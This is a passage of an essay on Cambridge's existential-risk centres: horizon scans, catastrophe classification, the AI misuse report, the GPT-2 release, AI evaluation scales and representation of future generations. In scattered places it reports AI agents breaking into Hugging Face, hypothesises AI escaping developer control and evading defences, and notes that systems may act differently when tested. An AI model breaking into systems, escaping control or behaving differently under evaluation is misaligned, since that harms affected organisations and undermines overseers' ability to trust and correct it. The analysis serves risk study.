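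After the first round of scoring, 34 issues remained, including a few that participants had rescued. Two or three people looked into each issue before a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016. Most of these people were not specialists in the issue, and none had proposed it. The participants then discussed all 34, scored them privately again and settled on 20. They voted to drop brain–machine interfaces, which they didn't consider biological engineering. One of the 20 was a new kind of gene drive that researchers were designing to fade out after some generations. Gene drives are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. Another issue was the growing role of defence agencies. DARPA, an American defence agency, had provided almost 60% of US funding for synthetic biology in 2014.

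A scan like this doesn't estimate how dangerous anything is. Novelty raises an issue's score, so a serious but well-known danger may not make the list. Wintle and colleagues also acknowledged that their participants worked only in Britain and the United States. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which repeated the exercise, drew on 38 people from 13 countries. There is some evidence that people use such lists. Wintle and colleagues report that the UK's Natural Environment Research Council has drawn on similar conservation scans for its strategic planning.

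### Sorting catastrophes by how they happen

A list of dangers doesn't show what the dangers have in common. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), six CSER researchers, including Martin Rees, proposed sorting them along three dimensions:

- The critical system affected, meaning one whose failure could make humanity much less able to survive in its current form.
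- The mechanism that spreads the failure around the world.
- The failure to prevent or limit the damage, whether by individuals, institutions or countries acting together.

An asteroid impact, for example, throws up dust that spreads through the air, blocks sunlight and ruins the food system, and people fail to prevent it because they can't deflect the asteroid. Avin and colleagues also list "weaponised artificial intelligence" as an example scenario, and describe how a cyberattack could spread from computer networks to mines, power plants and hospitals. The table gives an invented example of such an attack, in which criminals use AI to write a computer worm that finds new ways into industrial machinery as it spreads.

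| Dimension | In the worm scenario | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Electricity and water fail, then the food and health systems that need them | Manual controls and local reserves |
| Spread | The worm copies itself through networks that connect most countries | Separate networks for vital machinery |
| Failure by individuals | Operators put off security updates | Automatic updates and regular drills |
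| Failure by institutions | The regulator also has the job of promoting the industry | An independent regulator |
| Failure between countries | The first country attacked keeps it secret | A duty to warn others |

The conflicted regulator is drawn from the Fukushima disaster. Avin and colleagues note that the authorities supervising Japan's nuclear industry before the accident were also supposed to promote nuclear technology.

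Most of the remedies would work just as well if the worm came from a hostile army or from AI agents that had escaped their developer's control. Likewise, food production that doesn't need sunlight would help after an asteroid strike, a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. The main advantage of the method is that people can agree on a defence without agreeing on which threat is most likely. Avin and colleagues add that a remedy for several risks doesn't automatically deserve priority, because its cost and chance of working matter too.

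The method handles sudden breakdowns much better than lock-in. If people gradually lose control to AI but stay fed and healthy, no critical system has clearly failed. CSER researchers have since looked beyond single shocks, as in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues.

### Influencing the people who build AI

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI's long-term effects. It was an early chance to win over the researchers, and Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh both attended. Thousands of people signed an open letter published afterwards, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The attached research questions ranged from who is liable when a self-driving car crashes to how people could control far more capable systems.

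The letter made it easier for AI researchers to discuss safety without looking foolish, which is what Price had hoped a respectable centre would achieve. It's hard to say how much credit Cambridge deserves for this. The university says CSER influenced the Future of Life Institute, and cites a testimonial from the institute's president. But Tallinn helped found both organisations, so they would probably have had similar aims anyway.

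CSER's best-known work on AI began with a two-day workshop that it organised with FHI in Oxford in February 2017. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report of about 100 pages that covers only deliberate misuse of technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, credits it to 26 authors from 14 institutions.

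Brundage and colleagues' central argument was that AI reduces the work an attack takes. A fraudster used to have to choose between sending a million identical emails that hardly anyone believed and spending hours on one convincing email to a particular victim. With AI, the fraudster can send a million convincing emails. They expected the same change in hacking, propaganda and drone attacks. They wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and AI developers to borrow practices from computer security, such as hiring people to attack a system before criminals do.

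The forecast has been largely accurate about fraud and fakery, which AI has made easier. It excluded accidents, so it would not have covered OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

The University of Cambridge presents the report as a product of structured elicitation, but Brundage and colleagues describe a workshop followed by further research, and the report consists mostly of arguments, recommendations and open questions. That is a good way to write a report, but it protects less against groupthink than the scoring and rescoring in the horizon scan.

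In the same year, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, then CFI's executive director, published a paper on the rhetoric of an AI race. They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, having one and somebody winning it. Talk of a race can help start one, because each side speeds up when it hears that the other is rushing. They feared that a race would lead competitors to neglect safety and would raise the risk of conflict, and they suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead. President Trump used the kind of reasoning they described when he cited China in 2026 as a reason not to slow down. The paper doesn't seem to have made politicians less willing to reason this way.

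Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher and co-author of the misuse report, helped develop a role-play exercise called Intelligence Rising. Teams act as governments and AI companies, and decide over several rounds what to research, whom to cooperate with and how much to spend on safety. By 2024 the organisers had run 43 games over four years. They reported that races between teams made the simulated world less stable and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation.

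The games are weak evidence about the real world, because the same people wrote the rules, ran the sessions and interpreted the results. If the rules penalise teams that neglect safety, races will tend to end badly. The games are more useful as practice. An official who has lost control of a simulated AI company may notice the warning signs sooner in a real one, though checking this would require following up the players.

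*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by 19 authors including Avin and his CSER colleague Haydn Belfield, deals with what governments can physically control. Software is easy to copy, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. The authors gave four reasons why this helps regulators:

- Large data centres are hard to hide.
- A seller can refuse to supply chips to a particular buyer.
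- Officials can count chips and measure what they can do.
- Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

Counting chips can help a government detect the training of large AI models. Suppose it wants to know about any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that in practice, would need about 290,000 days to do that many. To finish in three months, a developer would need roughly 3,200 such chips, too many to buy or power without a lot of people noticing. The paper also warns that control over chips could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and that better methods would let developers do more with fewer chips.

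By the time the paper came out, the United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China for over a year, and European negotiators had agreed to use 10²⁵ operations as a threshold in the EU's AI law. The paper explained and organised a policy that governments had already started to adopt, so it can't have been the original cause.

### Measuring what AI systems can do

CFI's most important recent work on AI risk is experimental. Developers usually report how well a model does on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, but a single percentage doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong or how it will do on anything else. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to measure a model's abilities separately from any particular test.

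They wrote 18 scales for rating questions. Each runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. That question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

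The scale for the amount of work corrects the common mistake of assuming that a question models fail more often must require more skill. A model that gets simple additions right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so it will fail a question that contains ten additions much more often than a question with one, even though both require the same skill at arithmetic.

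The method then has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates every question on all 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues had it rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
2. The AI system under test answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers find the level at which the system succeeds half the time. That level is its ability.
4. To predict how the system will do on a new question, they compare its abilities with what the question demands.

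For example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Comparing the two sets of numbers both predicts the failure and explains it, because the system exceeds three of the demands but falls short of the second.

The method depends on GPT-4o's ratings, so Zhou and colleagues checked them against human ratings. Five people rated a sample of questions and reached a consensus through the Delphi method, an anonymous procedure with several rounds. The correlation between that consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhou and colleagues don't assume the human ratings are correct, and say that successful predictions would be further evidence for the scales.

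The researchers found that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers claim. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also relies heavily on several other abilities, and some tests of reasoning about time contain almost no hard questions. Among the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. The method predicted models' success on unfamiliar kinds of task better than the rival methods did.

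*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the study helps to resolve the argument over whether AI can reason, because the two sides had been using tests of very different difficulty. Other researchers have started to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025), for instance, uses them to help select a small set of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark, which makes testing cheaper.

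Reliable predictions would help with safety, since a hospital or power company could find out which jobs a system is likely to get wrong before relying on it. But the most capable model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is old by the standards of late 2026, and few of the questions involved acting over a long period, as AI agents do. The scales also measure what a system can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI's agents had the ability to break into Hugging Face, but the problem was that they used it. Zhou and colleagues think researchers could add scales for tendencies that affect safety. Such scales would be harder to trust, because a system might behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

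Sources differ on who deserves credit for this study. The business school says that the University of Cambridge led the work, while Microsoft's *ADeLe* introduces the method as the work of Microsoft researchers with Princeton and a university in Valencia. Both accounts have some basis, because Zhou was affiliated with CFI, Microsoft and the Valencian university. Claims about a centre's effect on the outside world are even harder to assess.

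### Did Cambridge change how OpenAI released GPT-2?

The 2021 case study is the most detailed account of what CSER has achieved, but it's a self-assessment. British universities submit such documents to a national exercise that affects their funding, so they have reason to present their work favourably. Six of the 12 pieces of supporting evidence are testimonials, some from people who worked with the centre. For example, CSER's researchers helped to set up a parliamentary group on future generations, and the group's coordinator vouches for the centre's role.

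The strongest claim of influence on AI concerns GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, which was remarkable then. OpenAI at first released only a version about 8% of the full size, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. The University of Cambridge says OpenAI delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation" in the report on malicious use.

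Brundage and colleagues had only asked whether it might be right to withhold or delay some findings, and whether researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks before publishing. They wrote that they wanted to "foster discussion" rather than propose a specific solution. They did make a much more general recommendation, that researchers let concerns about misuse influence their work.

Only four of the report's 26 authors worked at CSER, and three worked at OpenAI. In *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), OpenAI called the report the outcome of almost a year of joint work. So if OpenAI followed the report, it was partly following its own staff. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the report and OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2.

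That announcement quotes OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which the company said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. The announcement doesn't name the report as a reason for the decision. The University of Cambridge supports its claim with a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations. A statement from someone at OpenAI would have been much better evidence.

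The best independent evidence is Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which includes interviews with OpenAI staff. Some had already been thinking about the dangers of open publication when the report came out. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit and being startled by how good it was. Colleagues had warned against releasing the model before the American elections of November 2018. In January 2019, OpenAI's staff read a Google post that mentioned generating "realistic, long articles", and they wanted to set the terms of the debate before other companies released similar models. They also wanted to practise being cautious before it became essential.

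Shevlane does credit the report with making the idea of malicious use more concrete and laying some of the groundwork for the decision. One of its authors at OpenAI told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" about publication norms, and that doing something about them is harder. This suggests that at least some of the people involved saw a connection between the report and the decision.

In February, OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy for releasing the model again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that in May OpenAI adopted what it called a "staged release", with larger versions following one at a time.

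CSER's researchers helped to organise a discussion that included some of OpenAI's decision-makers, and it probably made OpenAI's decision easier to reach and explain. OpenAI might well have done the same without the researchers, given the other pressures its staff described. It is fair to say that the report contributed to the decision, but it is an overstatement to say that OpenAI acted "in accordance with the CSER recommendation".

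### What the delay achieved

It is unclear whether the delay made anyone safer. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after nine months, having found "minimal evidence of misuse". Its staff had monitored online forums and seen people discuss misusing GPT-2, but those people showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they couldn't see what skilled criminals or governments were doing.

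The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked, or that the model was never very dangerous. The delay also did not keep similar models from the public. Students at two universities built them independently. One student, in Munich, decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

The decision had a clearer effect on debate. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* credits it with starting the discussion. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes a dinner that the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a few weeks after the announcement, where the guests played the review panel of an imaginary company. The Partnership later issued *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, which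 makes six recommendations. The University of Cambridge says CSER's researchers worked on this project.

The case study goes further and claims "consequent behaviour change" across the field. Some developers did become more careful. Solaiman and colleagues mention that the builders of the GROVER model released it gradually, and that Hugging Face kept some of its models private. But a Lawfare article pointed out that researchers still didn't agree on what to publish, although it named the report on malicious use as one of the few documents to accept that limited release is sometimes right. In 2022 the company Stability AI at first gave people access to an image generator only through its own servers. The model itself leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

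Most leading AI companies now keep their best models on their own servers, as Brundage and colleagues had suggested developers might. They had also warned that companies shouldn't use the fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. Keeping models on company servers also protects products from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is doing it for that reason or to prevent misuse.

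The other AI claims in the case study have similar gaps. It says CSER had a "significant influence" on a European Commission policy paper on AI, but the evidence is a copy of the advice CSER sent. This proves the Commission received the advice, but showing that officials changed anything because of it would require a comparison with earlier drafts. The evidence that policymakers read the misuse report is better, because a House of Lords committee and an American government partnership both cited it, though each did so in a footnote.

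### Why nobody can measure the reduction in risk

Even a perfect record of influence wouldn't show that the centres had reduced existential risk. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year and a centre's work cuts it to 0.099%. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives a year in expectation, even counting only present people. But humanity will almost certainly survive next year either way. It would have to survive for about 69,000 years before the evidence favoured the lower figure by even two to one, and for nearly 700 years even if the centre had removed the risk altogether.

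Nobody can test CSER's effect on risk the way medical researchers test a drug, by comparing thousands of patients who get it with thousands who don't, because there is no world without CSER to compare with ours. Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove that the centre had failed, since the risk might have been higher without it.

People can instead measure changes that should happen along the way if the work is reducing the risk. The table gives some examples.

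| Sign | How someone could check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | Compare dated horizon scans with what happened later | Whether anyone acted on them |
| Good forecasts | See whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time | Whether the same experts can judge much rarer events |
| Better tests of AI | Use them to predict failures on new tasks | Whether developers take notice |
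| New safeguards | Ask the people who adopted them what persuaded them | Whether the safeguards work |
| Lasting safeguards | See whether companies keep them when they become expensive | Whether they cover the worst dangers |

The centres have done best on the sign of success that is easiest to check. Zhou and colleagues tested their scales on tasks the method hadn't seen, and anybody can repeat the test on a newer model. The case study's evidence on safeguards consists of testimonials and citations, which mostly show that people noticed the work. Lasting safeguards are the hardest to achieve. Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate protections would have counted as a new safeguard until February 2026, when the company dropped it.

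An organisation looking back over several years can nearly always find something that has improved. A centre's evidence of its influence would be more convincing if it wrote down in advance what it expected a piece of work to change, and by when, and had someone outside the centre check. In 2018, for example, CSER could have predicted how many leading AI companies would, by 2021, be assessing the risks of misuse before publishing new research. A wrong prediction would also have been useful, because it would have shown the centre's researchers which of their methods weren't working.

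## Who speaks for future people in government?

People born after 2100 can't vote against a government that drops a safeguard because it costs too much. *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018) describes another reason politicians have to neglect global risks. A country pays for its own precautions, but the benefits go to the whole world and to people who don't exist yet. If Britain spent £1 billion on making an AI catastrophe less likely, more than 99% of the living people it protected would be outside Britain.

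Even people who agree that future generations are owed something have to decide who should act for them. Governments have tried four main remedies:

- A parliamentary committee, whose members study long-term questions and press ministers about them.
- A commissioner, an official outside party politics who investigates and advises, and who can sometimes block a decision.
- A legal duty, which makes public bodies take long-term effects into account and show how they have done so.
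- A declaration, in which governments make a public promise that no court will enforce.

### Strong guardians and weak ones

Jones, O'Brien and Ryan compared bodies in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Singapore, Scotland and Wales. Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted longest. Its 17 members come from all parties in proportion to their seats in parliament. Since 1993 the committee has studied long-term questions of its own choosing and, every four years, replied to a government report on the country's future. It has little formal power over legislation, but the government has tended to adopt its replies.

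Hungary and Israel went further. From 2008, Hungary's commissioner investigated environmental complaints, taking on more than 200 substantial cases a year, and could call for a damaging activity to stop, with police backing. Israel's commissioner, appointed from 2001, could comment on bills in 12 policy areas and in effect veto them. A new Hungarian constitution later merged the commissioner into a single office with far fewer powers. In Israel, nobody was appointed to replace the first commissioner when the five-year term ended. Some Israeli politicians had complained about the cost, and others about interference in their work.

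Jones and colleagues saw a dilemma in this, because politicians abolish bodies strong enough to protect future generations and tolerate only those too weak to do so. The paper recommends weak bodies for Britain, at least at first, on the grounds that a small step is better than none.

The dilemma is plausible, but two abolished offices are weak evidence for it. Hungary merged all four of its parliamentary commissioners, not just this one. Jones and colleagues also count a long life as a sign of success, which favours bodies with little power, because nobody has much reason to abolish a committee that never gets in the way. Even those bodies can be abolished, as Britain's Sustainable Development Commission was in 2010, although it could only analyse and advise.

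### The parliamentary group

Jones and colleagues wanted to start with an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), an informal club of MPs and members of the House of Lords who share an interest, and later add a joint committee of both Houses to check every government bill for its effects on future generations. They also wanted any body representing future generations to have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology, because most existing bodies of this kind dealt mainly with the environment.

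According to CSER, Cambridge students set up the group in October 2017 and launched it in Parliament on 22 January 2018, ten days before the paper came out. The founders included the people who wrote the paper, and Martin Rees joined as a member. CSER hosted the group's secretariat, which handled its day-to-day work, for the first year. CSER researchers also spoke at a series of five events on technological risk.

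weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, gives an unusually frank account of what happened next. The author, whose first name is Sam, did most of the secretariat's work in 2019 and 2020, starting with about £30,000. Membership grew from 23 to 100 parliamentarians in under two years. The group's main success was to help persuade the House of Lords to set up a committee on how the government manages risk. Officials now look five years ahead at some risks, where they used to look two. But the public version of their risk register still leaves out AI risk, Sam found, although other government documents discuss it.

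In 2025, Sam revisited the scores the group had given itself in 2020 and 2021. The "attribution" score is the group's share of all the work outsiders did towards a change, and the "counterfactual" score is the chance that the change wouldn't have happened without the group. For example, if three organisations each do a third of the work and every part is essential, each has an attribution of 33% and a counterfactual of 100%. For Scotland's plan to appoint a future generations commissioner, Sam cut the group's attribution from 95% to 45% because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021. Sam also lowered the plan's importance from medium to low because it had made so little progress. These are one person's estimates of their own work, but they deserve more trust than most such claims because Sam revised them downwards.

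By 2023 the group was run by a single full-time organiser. A family emergency took her abroad in early 2024, and there was no money for a replacement. The group lost its registration that March. According to Sam, it registered again and resumed events in November 2025. The group and CSER had launched an inquiry into long-term policymaking in late 2019. The inquiry had produced interviews with senior decision-makers and a nearly finished report, but the group had not published the report by the end of 2025.

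### Lord Bird's bill

John Bird, who founded the *Big Issue* magazine and sits in the House of Lords, became the group's co-chair in 2019 and introduced a Future Generations Bill in January 2020. CSER's researchers advised on the draft, and the University of Cambridge says Bird confirmed that his campaign would not have started without the centre. The centre may well have prompted him, but Wales had already passed a law with much the same design.

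The first version of the bill would have created a UK commissioner and a joint parliamentary committee, and required public bodies to publish assessments of how their decisions affect future generations. According to the *APPG for Future Generations impact report*, it would also have required certain companies to report on how their activities affected national wellbeing. This provision was the most likely to reach AI developers, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. When Bird reintroduced the bill in 2021, its official summary of purposes no longer mentioned companies.

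In March 2020 Charalambous, in *We must look to the long-term*, counted 70 MPs who had expressed support for the bill, including the prime minister and the leader of the opposition. When the Lords debated the second version, 36 members spoke and nearly all welcomed its aim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022). It passed the Lords and reached the Commons in February 2022, but the session ended before MPs had passed it. Bird introduced it a third time that July. UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022) shows no further version by the end of October 2023.

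A bill from an individual member rarely becomes law unless the government finds time for it, so the prime minister's approval made little difference without a place in the timetable. In March 2026 a coalition of civil society groups made a more modest request, for a Parliamentary Committee for the Future (UK Youth Climate Coalition, *Giving Youth a Voice in Our Future*, 2026).

### What the Welsh duty can do

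The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies such as councils and health boards to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals. These bodies must try to meet the needs of the present without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. A commissioner advises them, reviews their progress and makes recommendations.

A public body must publish its response to these recommendations, but it can decline to follow them if it has a good reason or deals with the problem another way. Jones and colleagues therefore overstate the duty when they write that the Act obliges public bodies to follow them. The commissioner can't fine anyone or overturn a decision. Individuals can't easily use the Act either. When opponents of a school closure relied on it in 2019, a High Court judge described the duty as general and aspirational and refused to let the claim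 go ahead.

The commissioner must therefore rely mostly on persuasion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued publicly against a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and the First Minister cancelled it in 2019. He also cited the cost, so it's hard to say how much she influenced the decision. The Auditor General for Wales found in 2020 that public bodies were applying the Act but needed to do so more consistently. A year later, a committee of the Welsh parliament reported that short-term funding made it difficult for them to plan ahead.

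### Promises from the UN and the EU

In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which defines future generations as those that don't yet exist. The European Union endorsed it, and in March 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced the EU's first strategy on intergenerational fairness. The commissioner in charge, Glenn Micallef, said the hardest part had been agreeing on what "intergenerational fairness" meant, according to the European Policy Centre's *Glenn Micallef launches EU strategy to empower future generations*.

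The EU's strategy extends well beyond future generations to housing costs, pensions, care for the elderly and differences between regions. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, a campaign group, welcomes the strategy in *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) but thinks it may stretch the idea of intergenerational fairness too far. The foundation also regrets that the Commission left out an independent council with two chambers, which a panel of citizens had requested. The Commission instead promised an index of intergenerational fairness and a progress report by early 2028.

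The table shows whom each measure binds and where AI comes into it.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Nobody | Its members must study how technology affects society |
| Welsh Act | Public bodies in Wales | No mention, though the duty covers a council's use of AI |
| Lord Bird's bill | Nobody, as it never became law | No mention in its official summary |
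| UN Declaration | Nobody | General promises about new technologies; states made specific ones about AI in a separate Global Digital Compact |
| EU strategy | Nobody | An AI tool for analysing policies, and a planned report on "Fair Digital Futures" |

None of these measures restricts what an AI company may build. The EU's separate AI law does bind companies, but its main basis is the safety and rights of people alive today.

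### Whose aims would a guardian serve?

Ordinary representation works partly because voters can remove a representative who misjudges them. People born in 2200 can't remove anyone who holds office today. The main objection to giving them a guardian is that the guardian may pursue personal aims and claim the backing of people who can't contradict them. One guardian could demand a long pause in AI development because extinction would prevent future people from ever living. Another could oppose the pause because it would delay medicines that every later generation would use. Both could be sincere, and nobody could ask future people which guardian represents their wishes.

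The history of the parliamentary group shows how easily this can happen. Its founders wanted to concentrate on extreme technological risks. Under Sam it worked on pandemics, risk management and long-term decision-making, which, as weeatquince acknowledges, matched Sam's own interests. Sam's successor had a background in defence, and the group turned towards defence and Ukraine. These may all be good subjects, but the group's focus changed with its staff rather than with the needs of future people.

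Population size is no guide to how many seats future people should have. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, notes that including future people in decision-making raises practical questions as well as the puzzle of representing people who don't exist. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, future people outnumber the living by 12,500 to one. If seats were proportional to numbers, everybody now alive would share about a twentieth of one seat in a 650-seat parliament.

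Defenders of guardians can answer that having none favours living voters, who already make choices that future people will have to live with and have an obvious interest in passing on the burdens. They can also point out that courts appoint guardians for young children, who can't say what they want. But a child who had a bad guardian can grow up and complain while the guardian is still around to answer, which people born in 2200 won't be able to do.

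A narrower mandate would help more. The philosopher Rupert Read proposed a third house of Parliament, chosen by lot like a jury, that could veto laws threatening the "basic needs and fundamental interests" of future people. We can predict with little guesswork that they'll need food and won't want to live under a permanent dictatorship. Citizens chosen by lot are also less likely than appointed campaigners to share a single agenda, although voters couldn't remove them either. Jones and colleagues rejected the plan mainly because bodies with a veto hadn't lasted, but also had doubts about selection by lot.

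A narrow mandate works less well for AI, where people who agree about those basic interests still disagree about the facts. A jury that wanted only to prevent a catastrophe would have to decide, before using its veto, whether restricting powerful AI to a few companies would reduce the danger or, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, increase it. The jury would know no more about this than elected politicians do.

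The objection is much weaker against bodies that can only ask questions and publish the answers. If ministers had to state the long-term risks of each bill, as Jones and colleagues recommend, Parliament would still make the decision, and anyone who thought the ministers had misjudged future people's interests could say so. The drawback is that Parliament could ignore the stated risks.

Some campaigners would like to entrench a stronger guardian so that no later government could abolish it. In Britain they can't, because Parliament can repeal any law it has passed. That leaves future people with less protection, but it also lets each generation dismiss a guardian who has misjudged its interests.

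## Do the centres study the right risks in the right way?

Researchers who decide which futures count as catastrophes can mistake their own aims for those of future generations. Two researchers inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI in Oxford and Luke Kemp of CSER, made this charge in December 2021. In *Democratising Risk*, they argued that existing ways of studying existential risk weren't yet fit for purpose and might even add to the danger.

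### Whose good future?

They criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism, transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanists see value in people becoming something more than human, and total utilitarians aim for the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it. Few researchers hold all three views, but the approach shaped the field's vocabulary. By May 2021, other publications had cited Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk 1,046 times, while a paper proposing a different framework had 24 citations.

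In the later of those papers, Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe included humanity never reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature physically possible. By that definition, a future in which people lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for the next billion years without any major new technology belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find that strange. A defender can answer that two outcomes in one category needn't be equally bad, just as burglary and murder are both crimes. But researchers still use the category to decide what to look for, and a peaceful world without major new technology is an odd thing to guard against.

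Toby Ord's definition is less specific. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and says people can work out what that potential is during the long reflection, once they are safe. Cremer and Kemp consider this circular, since nobody can tell whether humanity is safe without knowing which losses would destroy its potential. The problem is real but smaller than they suggest. People can agree that extinction is bad without agreeing on the best future, just as doctors can treat pneumonia without a theory of perfect health. Cremer and Kemp accept this about extinction. But people who disagree about the best future will also disagree about choices such as a long pause in AI development, which some consider the safe option and a transhumanist would consider a lost future.

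Cremer and Kemp give thin evidence that the approach is unrepresentative. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Neither survey measured what the world's population wants from the far future, and Cremer and Kemp call for research that would. They also say that an unpopular view may be true.

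The criticism applies more to Bostrom's definition than to most of the work in Cambridge. Researchers can scan biology for new dangers, or ask how a cyberattack could spread from power stations to hospitals, without believing in galaxies full of digital minds. Shulman and Thornley count only living Americans in their argument for preventing catastrophes.

### Hazards and weak points

Cremer and Kemp also object to how the field looks for risks. Its best-known books list hazards, such as engineered pandemics, AI and asteroids, and discuss which of them could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp think that searching for one all-destroying hazard turns researchers into science fiction writers. Climate scientists and disaster researchers treat the hazard as only one part of a risk, along with how many people are exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how they respond.

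One of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. By itself this doesn't look like a global catastrophe. But if a nuclear war stopped people from renewing the particles, the warming they had been masking would arrive rapidly. Someone who studies nuclear war and climate engineering separately would miss this danger.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake in choosing between the methods. Suppose three kinds of shock threaten the world over a decade.

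| Shock | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then becomes a catastrophe | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes control | 1% | 50% | 0.5 points |
| A severe pandemic | 10% | 3% | 0.3 points |
| A regional nuclear war | 20% | 1% | 0.2 points |

AI is first on the list, so a researcher who studies hazards would work on it. Halving the chance of an escape would remove 0.25 points of risk. Sturdier food, power and health systems would remove more, 0.3 points, if they made every shock 30% less likely to turn into a catastrophe.

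That result assumes that the AI system, like an earthquake, doesn't seek out weak points. If a hostile AI system can get around the defences, the sturdier systems help only with the other two shocks and remove 0.15 points, so preventing the escape is the better choice. People who fear superintelligence usually have this sort of adversary in mind, and Cremer and Kemp don't really address this reason for focusing on a single hazard.

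Cremer and Kemp had a stronger point about evidence. In 2021, they complained that researchers put AI ahead of climate change partly because so few facts constrained speculation about it. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 provided some evidence about loss of control, but none about extinction. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written that autumn by two long-standing critics of environmental doom, says there is little sign that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. Much like Cremer and Kemp, it still recommends examining the actual pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind any number attached to them.

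### Dangerous remedies

If new technology causes most of the danger, one natural response is to look for ways to stop the worst of it. Cremer and Kemp found that the field's leading books hardly discussed this. Ord rated AI the largest risk of the century, yet in *The Precipice* he recommended research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying it. Countries have given up technologies before. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned hostile weather modification, and research seems to have dwindled. The criticism applies less now, because many people who worry about extinction want to slow or halt AI development.

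Their worry about emergency powers still applies. A government that believes extinction is near can justify almost any measure. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly extended surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Bostrom has described a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials can stop anyone who starts to build a weapon of mass destruction at home. He meant it as a response to technologies that might leave no other way to protect civilisation. But a state with that much surveillance could make itself permanent, which is the lock-in that the field is supposed to prevent.

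Cremer and Kemp proposed four reforms:

1. Study how likely a catastrophe is separately from how bad it would be and which futures are good.
2. State the moral and factual assumptions behind each assessment of a risk.
3. Adopt the methods of climate science and disaster research.
4. Bring in people with different values and backgrounds, and put policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens before governments act on them.

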